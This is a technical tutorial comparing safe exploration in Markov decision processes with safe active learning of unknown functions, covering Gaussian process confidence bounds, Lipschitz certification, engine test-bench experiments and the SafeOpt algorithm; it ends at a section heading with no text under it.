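# Safe exploration in Markov decision processes and safe learning of an unknown function: two safety problems compared

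## Background: decision processes, unknown safety functions and confidence bounds

Safe exploration is the task of learning about an unknown system by experimenting on it when some experiments would do serious harm. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) distinguish two such problems in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, a survey of eighteen algorithms. In the first, which they call function exploration, a learner chooses inputs to an unknown function and must avoid the unsafe ones. In the second, safe MDP exploration, an agent explores the states of a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a system that changes state as the agent acts. This problem has two further constraints, which the survey groups under the name ergodicity. Reachability requires a safe way to get to a new state, in one or more moves. Returnability requires a safe way back from there to a given set of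 safe states, usually over several moves.

An engine test bench is an example of function exploration. An engineer sets the engine speed and an actuation signal, waits, and reads off the pressure in the fuel rail. On the rig in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024), a bad combination of the two raises the rail pressure far enough to damage the injection system, and nobody knows beforehand where the bad combinations begin. Still, the engineer may dial in any setting that looks safe, whatever the previous one was. (This idealises a little: a real engine passes through intermediate settings, and the experiments on that rig ran along short ramps rather than jumping between isolated points.)

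A rover has to drive to each place it visits, so whether a place is safe to visit also depends on the routes to and from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simulated a rover on real Martian terrain. The rover could climb slopes of at most 30° and risked damage on anything steeper. The test area included a crater that it could enter but never leave, so it had to avoid the crater even if the whole descent was within the slope limit. A flat patch behind a ridge too steep to climb would be safe to stand on, but the rover would have no safe way to reach it.

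In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) deliberately chose the bandit setting over MDPs. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown rewards, and no pick affects which options are available next. They considered the MDP setting more general, but noted that a safe policy may not exist there, that the algorithms are far more complex, and that the method then available had no convergence guarantees.

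The kind of machine does not determine which problem one has. Although robots move, much safe learning on them is function exploration, because the engineer tunes a few controller settings between runs and scores each run as a whole. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning a dynamic problem into a static one. The controller handles the motion, which leaves only a function from settings to a score.

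### States, actions and policies

An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition rule that gives the next state, and a reward, which is a number attached to each action in each state. In the rover simulation, a state is a square of ground one metre across, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The transition rule is deterministic if each action in each state has one certain outcome, and stochastic if the rule gives only the probabilities of the possible next states. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the rule as a function of the state, the action and a random disturbance, which is equivalent to a table of probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

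A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest total reward over time, often counting later rewards for less, and it accepts bad outcomes along the way if they help in the long run. (Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the same exercise with the sign changed.)

Turchetta and colleagues simplified this setup for their rover by assuming that the transition rule is known and deterministic. They also used the symbol that normally stands for reward to denote safety. The agent therefore knows that "up" leads to the next square up the map, but not whether the climb is too steep.

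The test bench can be described in the same terms if each setting is a state and every setting has an action leading directly to every other. Reachability and returnability then hold automatically among the safe settings, so only the safety of each setting needs to be checked. The two constraints matter only when some of these direct moves are unavailable.

### Safety functions, thresholds and seeds

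Both problems usually define safety with an unknown function f that assigns a number to every input or state. A point x is safe when f(x) ≥ h, where h is a known threshold fixed in advance. For the engine, f might be the margin between the rail pressure and its permitted maximum, with h = 0. The learner evaluates f at one point at a time, and each reading is noisy. The algorithm of Sui and colleagues maximises the safety function itself, so every point it tries must score at least h. Other methods use separate functions for performance and safety.

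The learner cannot succeed without further assumptions. If it has no point known to be safe, its first trial may be unsafe, and one unsafe trial breaks the rule. The methods therefore start from a seed set, a collection of inputs or states established as safe by other means, such as the engine's factory settings or the flat ground around a landing site. The safe optimisation method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still assumes a non-empty seed set.

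A seed set alone is not enough for safe exploration. If f can be any function, then for any untried point, one function that agrees with every reading so far puts the point above h and another puts it below. No amount of data from other points can tell the two apart, so the learner must either stay in the seed set or risk trying an unsafe point. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about the function, and Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety function as an example of the impossible case. To leave the seed set safely, the learner needs to assume regularity, meaning that similar points have similar values.

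Kim and colleagues' classification of algorithms fits this argument. A few of the methods they list need no seed, including several evolutionary algorithms and two methods designed to avoid crashing simulations. These few methods all come from work that allows some unsafe trials.

### Gaussian processes and the confidence interval

The usual way to express regularity is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It can be pictured as a large bundle of curves of similar smoothness, any of which might be the true f. A measurement removes the curves that miss it by more than the noise allows. The remaining curves run close together near the measured point and diverge away from it. At every point, the curves' average height is the prediction and their spread measures its uncertainty.

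A function called the kernel controls the smoothness. Its value k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) before any data arrive, and for the common kernels it falls as the two points move apart. Let y be the list of the t readings taken so far, v the variance of the noise, K the t-by-t matrix of kernel values between the measured points, and k(x) the list of kernel values between those points and a new point x. With a prior mean of zero, the updated mean and variance at x are

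μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x)

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value and loses whatever the measured points reveal about x.

For example, suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the learner takes a single measurement, f = 2. At a nearby point with kernel value 0.9, the mean is 0.9 × 2 / 1.01, or about 1.78, and the standard deviation σ is about 0.44. At a more distant point with kernel value 0.5, the mean falls to 0.99 and σ rises to 0.87.

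The algorithms turn these two numbers into an interval, μ(x) ± √β·σ(x), and certify a point as safe if the lower end is at or above h, even if nobody has visited the point. With h = 0 and an interval of two standard deviations each way, the nearby point is certified safe because its lower end is 0.89, but the further point is not, because its lower end is −0.74 even though its predicted value is well above h.

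The number β sets the width of the interval, and so trades caution against speed. A small β certifies points early and sometimes wrongly; a large one protects the learner but may stop it from getting anywhere. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, showed how to choose it for a given failure probability δ. A normally distributed value lies more than √β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most e^(−β/2). The interval has to hold at every one of the |D| points in the domain, so this chance is multiplied by |D|. It also has to hold in every round, so the permitted δ is divided among the rounds in shrinking portions. The result for round t is

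β = 2 log(|D| t² π² / 6δ)

and with probability at least 1 − δ no interval fails at any point in any round. For 1,000 points and δ = 0.1, the values in their synthetic experiments, this gives about 4.7 standard deviations in round 2 and 6.9 in round 1,000. At 4.7 the nearby point of the example is no longer certified: its lower end falls to about −0.3.

That formula assumes that f really is a random draw from the Gaussian process in use. For a fixed f that is merely smooth, Srinivas and colleagues proved a different one, on which both Sui and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues rest their safety guarantees:

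β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

Here B bounds the square of a norm that measures how rough f is relative to the kernel, and γ is the most information that t readings could give about f. The constant is so large that, with the kernel and noise of the example and δ = 0.1, the interval in round 2 extends more than 130 standard deviations in each direction, which is too wide to certify anything of interest.

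So practitioners set β to a small constant. Stenger and colleagues report that most applications use 2 or 3, and they acknowledge that the resulting behaviour may still be usefully cautious. (They and Kim and colleagues write the interval as μ ± β·σ, so a β of 2 means two standard deviations in their notation and about 1.4 in the notation used here.) Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that using such constants forfeits the theoretical guarantee. In their numerical experiments, the true function left the interval even in fairly benign settings. A tighter valid formula exists and performed well in their tests, but it still needs a bound on the norm of f, and they know of no way to get one from the sort of knowledge engineers have. When they supplied a wrong bound, significant safety violations followed.

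The kernel may also be wrong. Somebody has to choose its length scale, a parameter that sets how fast similarity fades with distance, and this choice determines whether a given point in the example receives the value 0.9 or 0.5. Stenger and colleagues cite a case in which badly specified kernel parameters led to safety violations. A confidence interval is reliable only if the model used to compute it is, and in a safety problem the learner cannot freely collect data to check the model.

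### The Lipschitz assumption

A cruder form of regularity limits how steep f can be. The function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every pair of points x and x′, where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. If the engine's pressure margin is at least 10 bar at one setting and L is 2 bar per unit of distance, the margin three units away is at least 10 − 3 × 2 = 4 bar.

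Six units away, the same calculation gives −2 bar, so the learner cannot try that setting until it has measured a closer one. In general, a safe point x′ with lower bound l(x′) certifies x when l(x′) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, and the safe set grows by repeating this step from newly certified points. If L is set too low, the calculation can certify an unsafe point. For example, if the margin can fall by 4 bar per unit, the certified setting three units away might be 2 bar over the limit.

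Both Sui and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant L in addition to the Gaussian process. The process supplies the lower bounds, and L extends them to neighbouring points. Sui and colleagues add that one can also certify a point directly from its own interval, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this. The algorithm of Fiedler and colleagues relies only on L and a bound on the noise for safety. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe point to try next, so a poor choice of β can waste trials but cannot cause an accident. They argue that an engineer can get L from physical knowledge or a good simulation. This seems fair for many machines, and one can at least discuss L with the people who built the machine. Stenger and colleagues nevertheless warn that finding a valid upper bound is not trivial in practice.

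### Which violations count, and how many

Kim and colleagues reserve the term "safety constraint" for limits whose violation does damage, such as breaking equipment or killing someone. A feasibility constraint only marks which results are of practical use. For example, an engine setting that delivers too little torque is infeasible, and trying it wastes only a few minutes, while a setting that bursts the fuel line is unsafe. A setting can be infeasible without being unsafe, and vice versa. The learner can find a feasibility boundary by crossing it, but it has to estimate a safety boundary from the safe side.

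Stenger and colleagues similarly distinguish constrained from safe Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic model to search for the best input to an unknown function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. In the constrained kind, only the final answer must respect the limits, while in the safe kind every trial must. They use a controller's overshoot as an example of both, so the label depends on the consequences of a violation rather than on the quantity measured.

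The failure budget lies between these. It is the number of unsafe trials the learner may make before the whole attempt counts as failed. A budget above zero suits failures that are unwelcome but tolerable, such as the crash of a computationally intensive simulation. It also lets the learner observe unsafe points, though these may yield little data, since a crashed run often shows that the limit was crossed but not by how much. With a budget of zero, the learner never observes an unsafe point and can only extrapolate about the unsafe region.

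Accidents can happen even with a budget of zero, because the guarantees of Sui and colleagues and of Turchetta and colleagues hold with probability 1 − δ. That probability covers the whole run jointly. Some other guarantees apply to each step separately, such as the probabilistic constraints described by Brunke and colleagues. They place these between hard constraints, which always hold, and soft constraints, which the learner is only encouraged to respect. A per-step guarantee can be much weaker than a joint one with the same probability. If each step is safe with probability 0.95 and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has about a 0.6% chance of being safe throughout.

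A learner that accepts some failures can gain certainty about which choices are unsafe. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) studies a bandit problem and an MDP in which the learner may experience some unsafe events. Its bandit algorithm detects every unsafe option in a finite expected number of rounds, and its MDP algorithm does the same for unsafe state-action pairs. In both problems, there is a trade-off between how quickly the learner detects the dangers and how often it encounters them.

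## Learning a function while avoiding unsafe inputs

In function exploration, a learner tries to model an unknown function accurately over all the inputs where measuring is safe. This function can differ from the safety function. For example, an engineer may want to model exhaust emissions at every engine setting, while the rail pressure determines whether a setting is safe. From here on, f is the function to learn and g is the safety function, and an input x is safe when g(x) ≥ h.

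Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) state the problem formally in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*. The learner starts with a few measured inputs and may make T further measurements. Each measurement at x returns noisy readings of f(x) and g(x). The learner has to pick the T inputs so that, with high probability, every reading of g reaches the safety threshold, and so that the readings of f together support a good model of f.

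Success means low error over the safe inputs. In their experiments, Li and colleagues measure error only on safe test data, so errors in the unsafe region don't count against the learner. The true error is unknown during learning, so the learner tries to reduce its predicted uncertainty instead. Each measurement at an unsafe input counts as a failure.

Learning a function while avoiding unsafe inputs is usually called safe active learning, "active" because the learner chooses its own data. Bayesian optimisation is easier in one respect, because it can ignore a safe region once the data show that the best input lies elsewhere, whereas a safe active learner has to cover the whole region.

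As on the test bench, any input may follow any other, so past measurements restrict the next one only through what the learner knows, though that restriction can still be severe. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) points out that confidence in safety is concentrated near the inputs already measured, which keeps exploration local, and proposes using data from a related task to overcome this. If a second safe region lies beyond a band of unsafe settings, an engineer could switch directly to a setting in that region, but the learner has no evidence that it is safe.

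### Two models and one choice

In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) present the algorithm that later work on safe active learning builds on. They intended it for combustion engines and gas turbines, where measurements are limited and measuring at an unsafe input can cause damage. Schillinger's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments* (2019), came from a project at the engineering firm Bosch. It explains the algorithm in detail and adapts it to a real engine.

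The algorithm uses two Gaussian processes. One is an ordinary regression model of f. The other models safety as a number between −1 and 1, which Schillinger likens to the health of the system. Positive values are safe and negative values are unsafe. The engineer computes this number from the monitored outputs with a formula fixed in advance. For the fuel rail, the formula was 1 minus the ratio of the pressure to its permitted maximum. With a maximum of 200 bar, a reading of 150 bar would give a health of 0.25.

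In the original version, the safety model can learn from health values, from labels ("safe" or "unsafe"), or from a mixture, because some sensors give a graded reading only in part of the range. A machine may tolerate a temperature slightly over the limit for long enough to measure it, but not one far over. The sensor that measures an engine's air-fuel mixture has the opposite limitation. At one end of the safe range, it shows that the setting is safe but not by how much. With mixed data, the exact formulas for the safety model's mean and variance no longer apply, so the algorithm has to approximate them.

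Each round then runs as follows:

1. For each candidate input, the regression model gives a standard deviation σ_f(x), and the safety model gives a predicted health μ_g(x) with its own standard deviation σ_g(x).
2. The learner rules out every candidate whose probability of being safe is below a required level, 1 − α.
3. Among the remaining candidates, it picks the one with the largest σ_f(x).
4. It measures there, computes the health value, and updates both models.

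(The implementation uses a numerical optimiser rather than a list of candidates, but the result is meant to be the same.) For a normal distribution, the test in the second step is equivalent to

μ_g(x) − ν σ_g(x) ≥ 0

where ν is the number of standard deviations that matches the required level: 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. This is the same kind of test as the confidence interval of the previous section, with ν in place of √β.

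Schreiter and colleagues tried the scheme on holding an inverted pendulum upright. A pendulum moves through states, but they framed the task as policy exploration, so the learner chooses among ways of controlling the pendulum.

### Entropy and variance as goals

The rule in the third step comes from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and a learner that measures where the entropy is highest removes the most uncertainty about that reading. For a normal distribution the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), which rises whenever σ rises. Ranking inputs by entropy and ranking them by standard deviation therefore give the same order, as Tebbe and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*. They write the problem in what is now its common form:

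maximise σ_f(x) subject to P(x is unsafe) ≤ α

Other information criteria can take the place of σ_f without any change to the constraint.

The variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the learner took its readings, not on their values. With a known kernel and no danger, an engineer could therefore plan every measurement in advance. The safety constraint changes this because it depends on the predicted health, which the readings do affect. A learner that finds the pressure lower than expected can therefore go further on its next query.

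Li and colleagues observe that entropy puts too much emphasis on the border of the domain, where a point has neighbours on one side only. For learning without safety constraints, they correct for this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the learner also had readings scattered over the whole domain, so a point scores highly only if readings elsewhere would reduce the uncertainty about it. Under a safety constraint, the preference for borders tends to send the learner to the edge of the region it considers safe. This often helps, because measurements at the edge are the ones that let the region grow. That growth is a side effect of using entropy, whereas SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, pursues it deliberately.

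### A worked example

Suppose the quantity to learn is also the one to keep safe, as with the rail pressure, and it must stay below a critical value of 10. At input A, the model predicts 8 with a standard deviation of 1. The critical value is two standard deviations above the prediction, so A is safe with probability 0.977. At input B, the model also predicts 8, but with a standard deviation of 2. The critical value is only one standard deviation above the prediction, so B is safe with probability 0.841.

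B is the more informative measurement, but at a required level of 0.95 the learner has to reject it and measure A. To pass with a standard deviation of 2, B would need a predicted value of about 6.7 or less. The objective favours uncertain inputs but the constraint excludes them, so when both depend on the same quantity, the learner moves outward in moderate steps.

Measuring A may allow the learner to measure B afterwards. Suppose the model's errors at A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and a noise-free reading at A is exactly 8. The standard deviation at B then falls from 2 to 1.2, and the probability that B is safe rises to 0.952, so the learner can measure it next. With a correlation of 0.7, the probability would rise to only about 0.92, and the learner would need another measurement before B.

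### What a real engine required

The calculation above and the original algorithm both assume the kernel is known. In *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of the algorithm on a real system, and found this assumption to be a major drawback. One way to get the kernel parameters is to measure a spread of points in a region already known to be safe. But engineers would normally model a system of this complexity with about 25 measurements, and this step would use up a large share of them.

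They estimated the parameters during the run instead, which is risky because, with few data, the estimated length scale of the safety model tends to be too long. The model then treats health as changing slowly and extends the safe region much too far. Schillinger shows this with an artificial example in which parameters learned from three measurements massively overestimate the safe region, while parameters learned from thirty describe it well. A poor length scale in the regression model does much less harm, since it only causes the measurements to be badly spaced.

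Their remedy was to cap the length scale, based on a rough argument. A Gaussian process with the kernel they used and length scale λ crosses zero from below, on average, 1/(2πλ) times per unit of distance. Suppose there is a single input running from 0 to 1, with one connected safe region that does not fill the whole range. The health crosses zero from below once if the region is in the middle or at the right end, and never if it is at the left end. If these three cases are equally likely, the average is 2/3, which gives λ ≈ 0.24. So they fixed the length scale at a quarter of the input range for the first five steps, capped it at a quarter until the learner had ten points, and then capped it at half until the learner had twenty.

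They motivate this rather than derive it, and say that it worked well in practice. It guards against the worst error, which is starting with a length scale that is far too long, but it cannot protect a machine whose health drops sharply over a tenth of the range.

Labels without health values also caused problems. In another of Schillinger's artificial examples, the learner made five unsafe queries in a row, all close together, before it returned to safety. It chose queries where f was uncertain, but an unsafe query returned no reading of f, so the uncertainty remained. The label "unsafe" also shows only that the health is below zero, so the model could estimate a value just below zero and still predict that a neighbouring point was safe. For the engine, Schillinger and colleagues therefore used ordinary regression on health values. If a query was unsafe, the automation measured a nearby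 safe point instead.

Their engine also violated the assumption that any input may follow any other, because engine speed cannot jump and changing the inputs too fast makes the pressure overshoot. They therefore returned the engine to one fixed safe setting after every measurement, and required a number of waypoints between that setting and the next query to pass the safety test too. Since every query starts from the same setting, the previous query again does not affect which queries are allowed next. However, the learner cannot query safe settings that it cannot reach safely in a straight line from the fixed one.

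### Learning a differential equation

*Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer, 2024) applies the same constrained choice to a system whose state changes on its own. The unknown function is the right-hand side of a differential equation, which gives the system's rate of change in each state. The learner can only choose a starting state, let the system run, and record noisy readings of the states that follow. It cannot measure the function itself, even with noise. It also cannot steer the system to an interesting state, because steering would require the equation it is trying to learn.

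A query is therefore a starting state, and its result is a whole time series. To score a starting state, the method draws many possible right-hand sides of the differential equation from the Gaussian process and computes the path each would produce. If the paths diverge widely, a real run would show which of the sampled equations are wrong. Glass and colleagues measure this divergence by the entropy of the predicted series or by the covariance of the simulated paths. These measures would be equivalent if the paths were normally distributed, but paths computed from a differential equation generally are not. The method also uses the simulated paths to estimate the probability that the system stays within its limits at every recorded time, and it considers only starting states for which this probability is high enough.

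They tested the method on two simulated systems with two variables each. The first was the Van der Pol oscillator, where both variables had to stay between −4 and 4 for three units of time. Starting from a single recorded run, the method learned a good model after two or three further measurements, while choosing starting states at random took many more. It also identified the safe starting states faster. Results on a model of predator and prey populations were similar.

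This is decent evidence that the choice of starting states matters, but weaker evidence about safety. The comparison was only with random choice, and Glass and colleagues report how well the model classified starting states as safe or unsafe, not how many of the runs it chose broke the limits. The set-up also requires being able to place the system in any starting state, which is simple in a simulation but may not be on a physical machine.

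### Pretrained query policies

All these methods have to refit their models and solve an optimisation problem before each query. On Schillinger's engine this took about 2.2 seconds on average, which is acceptable on a test bench but too slow for a system that needs an immediate answer. The computation time for an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of data points.

Li and colleagues do this work in advance, which they call amortising it. They train a neural network to take in the measurements so far and the number of queries left, and to output the next input directly. The network trains on random pairs of functions drawn from Gaussian processes, one to learn and one for safety, and uses no real data. They choose safety functions that are likely to be safe in the middle of the domain, because the initial data in real applications usually come from well inside the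 safe region.

A network of this kind needs a training score that varies smoothly, and a hard constraint does not provide one. Li and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. For a single query, the score is

−log p(y) − log max(α, P(x is unsafe))

where p(y) is the probability density that the model gave to the reading y before the measurement. A surprising reading scores highly, and on average uncertain inputs give more surprising readings. The second term rewards safety, but only until the probability of being unsafe falls to α, which they set at 0.05. Below that, extra safety earns nothing.

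The older method prohibits inputs that are too likely to be unsafe, but this score only penalizes them, so enough uncertainty about f can outweigh the danger. Input B has twice the standard deviation of input A, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the first term of its score. Its probability of being unsafe is 0.159 against a floor of 0.05, which subtracts log(0.159/0.05), or 1.15, so A still scores higher. But if f and g were separate functions and B were four times as uncertain as A about f, the gain would be 1.39 and B would score higher, although it would be no safer than before.

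The network still performed well in tests. Li and colleagues ran it five times on each of five tasks: two standard test functions, data on a rocket booster, engine measurements, and a high-pressure fluid system with seven inputs. More than 95% of its queries were safe on every task. Its final models were about as accurate as those of the conventional method, except on one test function and the fluid system, where they were slightly less accurate. It was 10 to 600 times faster than the alternatives. On the fluid system, it took less than 0.1 seconds per query, compared with 8.4 seconds for one of the faster alternatives.

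On the recorded datasets, the learner used the available data point nearest to the one it had selected, so an unsafe query could not damage anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network has no theoretical safety guarantee, but they argue that existing guarantees usually depend on well-chosen kernel parameters, which engineers rarely have at the start. The experience with the fuel system supports their argument, but it is a reason to distrust both approaches rather than to prefer the network.

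### Safety per query and over a whole run

The constraint in all these methods applies to one query at a time. If each query has a probability of at most α of being unsafe, the expected number of failures in n queries and the probability of at least one failure are both at most nα. For the 25 measurements of a typical engine model, the expected number of failures is at most 0.25 when α = 0.01 and at most 1.25 when α = 0.05.

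When uncertainty about f is correlated with uncertainty about g, the learner will often choose an input that only just meets the safety limit, because it looks for uncertain inputs. The actual risk is then close to the permitted risk, rather than much lower.

Schreiter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure, which Kim and colleagues describe as a bound on the expected number of failures. Schreiter (2020) also derives a failure bound in *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes*, under assumptions about the system. An engineer can limit the risk over the whole run by dividing the permitted risk among the queries. For a total risk of 5% over 25 queries, α has to be 0.002, and ν rises from 1.64 to about 2.88. Input A, at 0.977, would then also fail the test.

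Under the stricter safety level, the learner gains less information and sometimes needs more computing time. When a query is a whole path rather than a point, the usual method estimates its safety from random simulations, and estimating very small probabilities takes very many of them. Tebbe and colleagues proved a bound that requires far fewer simulations, and validated their method on a real engine example.

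The acceptable risk per query depends on the consequences of a failure. Glass and colleagues suggest requiring a lower probability of safety where a violation only wastes time and a higher one where it damages the system. Schillinger required 99% in some experiments and 50% in others. At 50%, ν is zero, so an input passes whenever its predicted health is positive, however uncertain the prediction. That can be reasonable if a separate controller will intervene before anything breaks, though even attempting an unsafe setting strains the engine and may trigger an emergency shutdown.

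Dividing the risk does not help if the model is wrong. A length scale that is too long makes σ_g too small at many inputs, so failures come in groups, as in Schillinger's run of five failures. A smaller α only widens the safety margin by a few multiples of a standard deviation that is too small.

If the model is correct, a limit on the whole run requires much less than the joint guarantee of Srinivas and colleagues, which also covers points the learner never tries. Sui and colleagues accept the wider intervals that come with this guarantee because SafeOpt compares intervals across the whole domain to decide which inputs are safe and which of them to measure next.

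## How the set of known-safe inputs grows, and how the best input in it is found

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, looks for the input that maximises an unknown function f while trying only safe inputs. As before, f is also the safety function. The best input may lie outside the seed set, so the learner has to enlarge the set of inputs it knows to be safe while it searches.

### The certification rule

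SafeOpt extends the safe set with the Lipschitz rule described earlier. If repeated measurements give f(x′) to within some error ε, a safe input x′ certifies x when

f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Repeating the rule from newly certified inputs until it adds nothing new gives the certifiable set. (Sui and colleagues call this set "reachable", but nothing moves here.)

For example, take eight inputs at positions 0 to 7 on a line, with L = 1, h = 0 and no noise, so ε = 0. The only seed is input 0.

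| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of f | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Round of certification | seed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | never | never | never |

Input 0 has the value 1, so it certifies inputs up to one unit away, and the set grows to {0, 1}. Input 1 has the value 2 and certifies inputs up to two units away, which gives {0, 1, 2, 3}. Input 2 then certifies input 4. The value at input 4 is exactly at the threshold, so input 4 can't certify any others, and the set stops at {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}.

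Inputs 6 and 7 are safe, but the learner can never certify them. An input that certifies x also certifies every input closer to it than x is. So on a line, the learner cannot certify inputs beyond an unsafe one, even though it could jump straight to them.

Even a cleverer rule could not let the learner try input 6 and still guarantee safety. Another function could have the same values at inputs 0 to 4, followed by −1, −2 and −3. It would also satisfy L = 1, and the learner could not distinguish it from the original by measuring inputs 0 to 4. A learner that tries input 6 on the original function would therefore also try it on the other one, where that input is unsafe.

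This is why no safe learner can be guaranteed to find the global optimum. If the line continued with values of 2 and 3 at inputs 8 and 9, the global maximum would be 3, but a safe learner starting from input 0 could reach at most 2, at input 1 or 2. Sui and colleagues therefore judge a learner against the best input in the certifiable set.

Noise makes this set smaller. In the example, any ε above zero stops the learner at the seed, because 1 − ε − 1 is negative. If the seed were input 1 and ε were 0.5, the learner could certify inputs 0 to 3 but not input 4.

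### How SafeOpt chooses its next measurement

In practice the learner has a confidence interval for f(x) rather than its value. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all earlier ones at the same input, so intervals never widen and certified inputs stay certified. Let l(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper ends. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner certifies new inputs by the rule above, with l(x′) in place of f(x′) − ε.
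2. It finds the expanders. These are the certified inputs x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x″) ≥ h at some uncertified x″. If f(x) turned out to be as high as its interval allows, x would certify something new.
3. It finds the possible maximisers, which are the certified inputs whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in the certified set.
4. It measures at the expander or possible maximiser with the widest interval.

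Suppose that, partway through a noisy version of the example, the learner has certified inputs 0 to 3 and has these intervals:

| Input | Interval | Width | Expander | Possible maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | no | no |
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 2.0 | yes | yes |

Input 1 is three units from input 4, the nearest uncertified input, so it would need an upper end of at least 3 to be an expander. Input 0 cannot be the best input, because its upper end of 1.1 is below the 1.8 that input 1 is known to achieve. The learner measures at input 3, which has the widest interval. If the reading narrows that interval to between 0.7 and 1.3, input 3 is no longer a possible maximiser, but it remains an expander.

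The learner can stop when no expander or possible maximiser has an interval wider than ε. It then reports the certified input whose interval has the highest lower bound.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe and finds a near-optimal input under these assumptions:

- f is Lipschitz continuous with the known constant L.
- The squared norm of f is at most a known number B.
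- The noise averages zero and never exceeds a fixed bound.
- The seed set is not empty, and every seed is safe.
- The learner uses the cautious formula for β given earlier, with its factor of 300.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every input the learner tries is then safe, and from round t* onwards the input it would report is within ε of the best value in the certifiable set for error ε. The round t* is the smallest t for which

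t / (βγ) ≥ C (n + 1) / ε²

where γ is the quantity from the formula for β, n is the number of inputs in the noise-free certifiable set, and C = 8 / log(1 + 1/v) for noise of variance v.

In the proof, inputs can only drop out of the two groups while the certified set stays the same, and the widest interval among them shrinks. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next measurement certifies something new or the learner has certified everything it can at error ε. The factor n + 1 appears because the certified set can grow only a limited number of times.

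The theorem shows that the learner eventually succeeds, but the bound on t* is far too loose for planning experiments. For a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and only five certifiable inputs, t* is more than 30 billion.

Sui and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for learners that certify an input from its own interval as well as from its neighbours. This bound is worse because the size of the whole domain replaces n + 1, but the learner may expand the safe set faster in practice. The learner also depends less on L, and a practitioner can drop L altogether by setting it to infinity.

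### Tests on synthetic functions, films and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two methods that choose the input with the highest upper confidence bound. GP-UCB, from Srinivas and colleagues, ignores safety and chooses from the whole domain, while Safe-UCB chooses only from the certified set.

The synthetic test used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a grid of 50 by 50 points, with 100 random safe seeds for each function. After 100 rounds, SafeOpt had found better inputs than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it neglected inputs just above the threshold, which have low values but may help certify better inputs as safe. GP-UCB found even better inputs, some of them outside the set that could be certified as safe, but it made a number of unsafe choices, which SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely did.

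The film test used ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The learner recommended films to a new user for 300 rounds, and a film was "unsafe" if the user had rated it below the average of all ratings. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal* to one user, who had rated them all above this threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation to the same user, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below the threshold. SafeOpt covered slightly more of the certifiable films than Safe-UCB. The test barely compares how well the methods find the best film, because ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and every method soon found a top-rated film.

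The medical test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Each input was a configuration of electrodes, and f was the resulting activity in the leg muscles. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 configurations. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the certifiable set.

These results support restricting the search to certified inputs, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. Sui and colleagues estimated L for the synthetic functions from other functions of the same kind, and fitted the kernel for the rat experiments to recorded stimulations. A learner facing a new patient would have less information. Sui and colleagues also did not report their exact settings. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) infer from the description that the experiments used some heuristic in place of the β from the proof (*On Safety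 in Safe Bayesian Optimization*).

### StageOpt: expand first, optimise later

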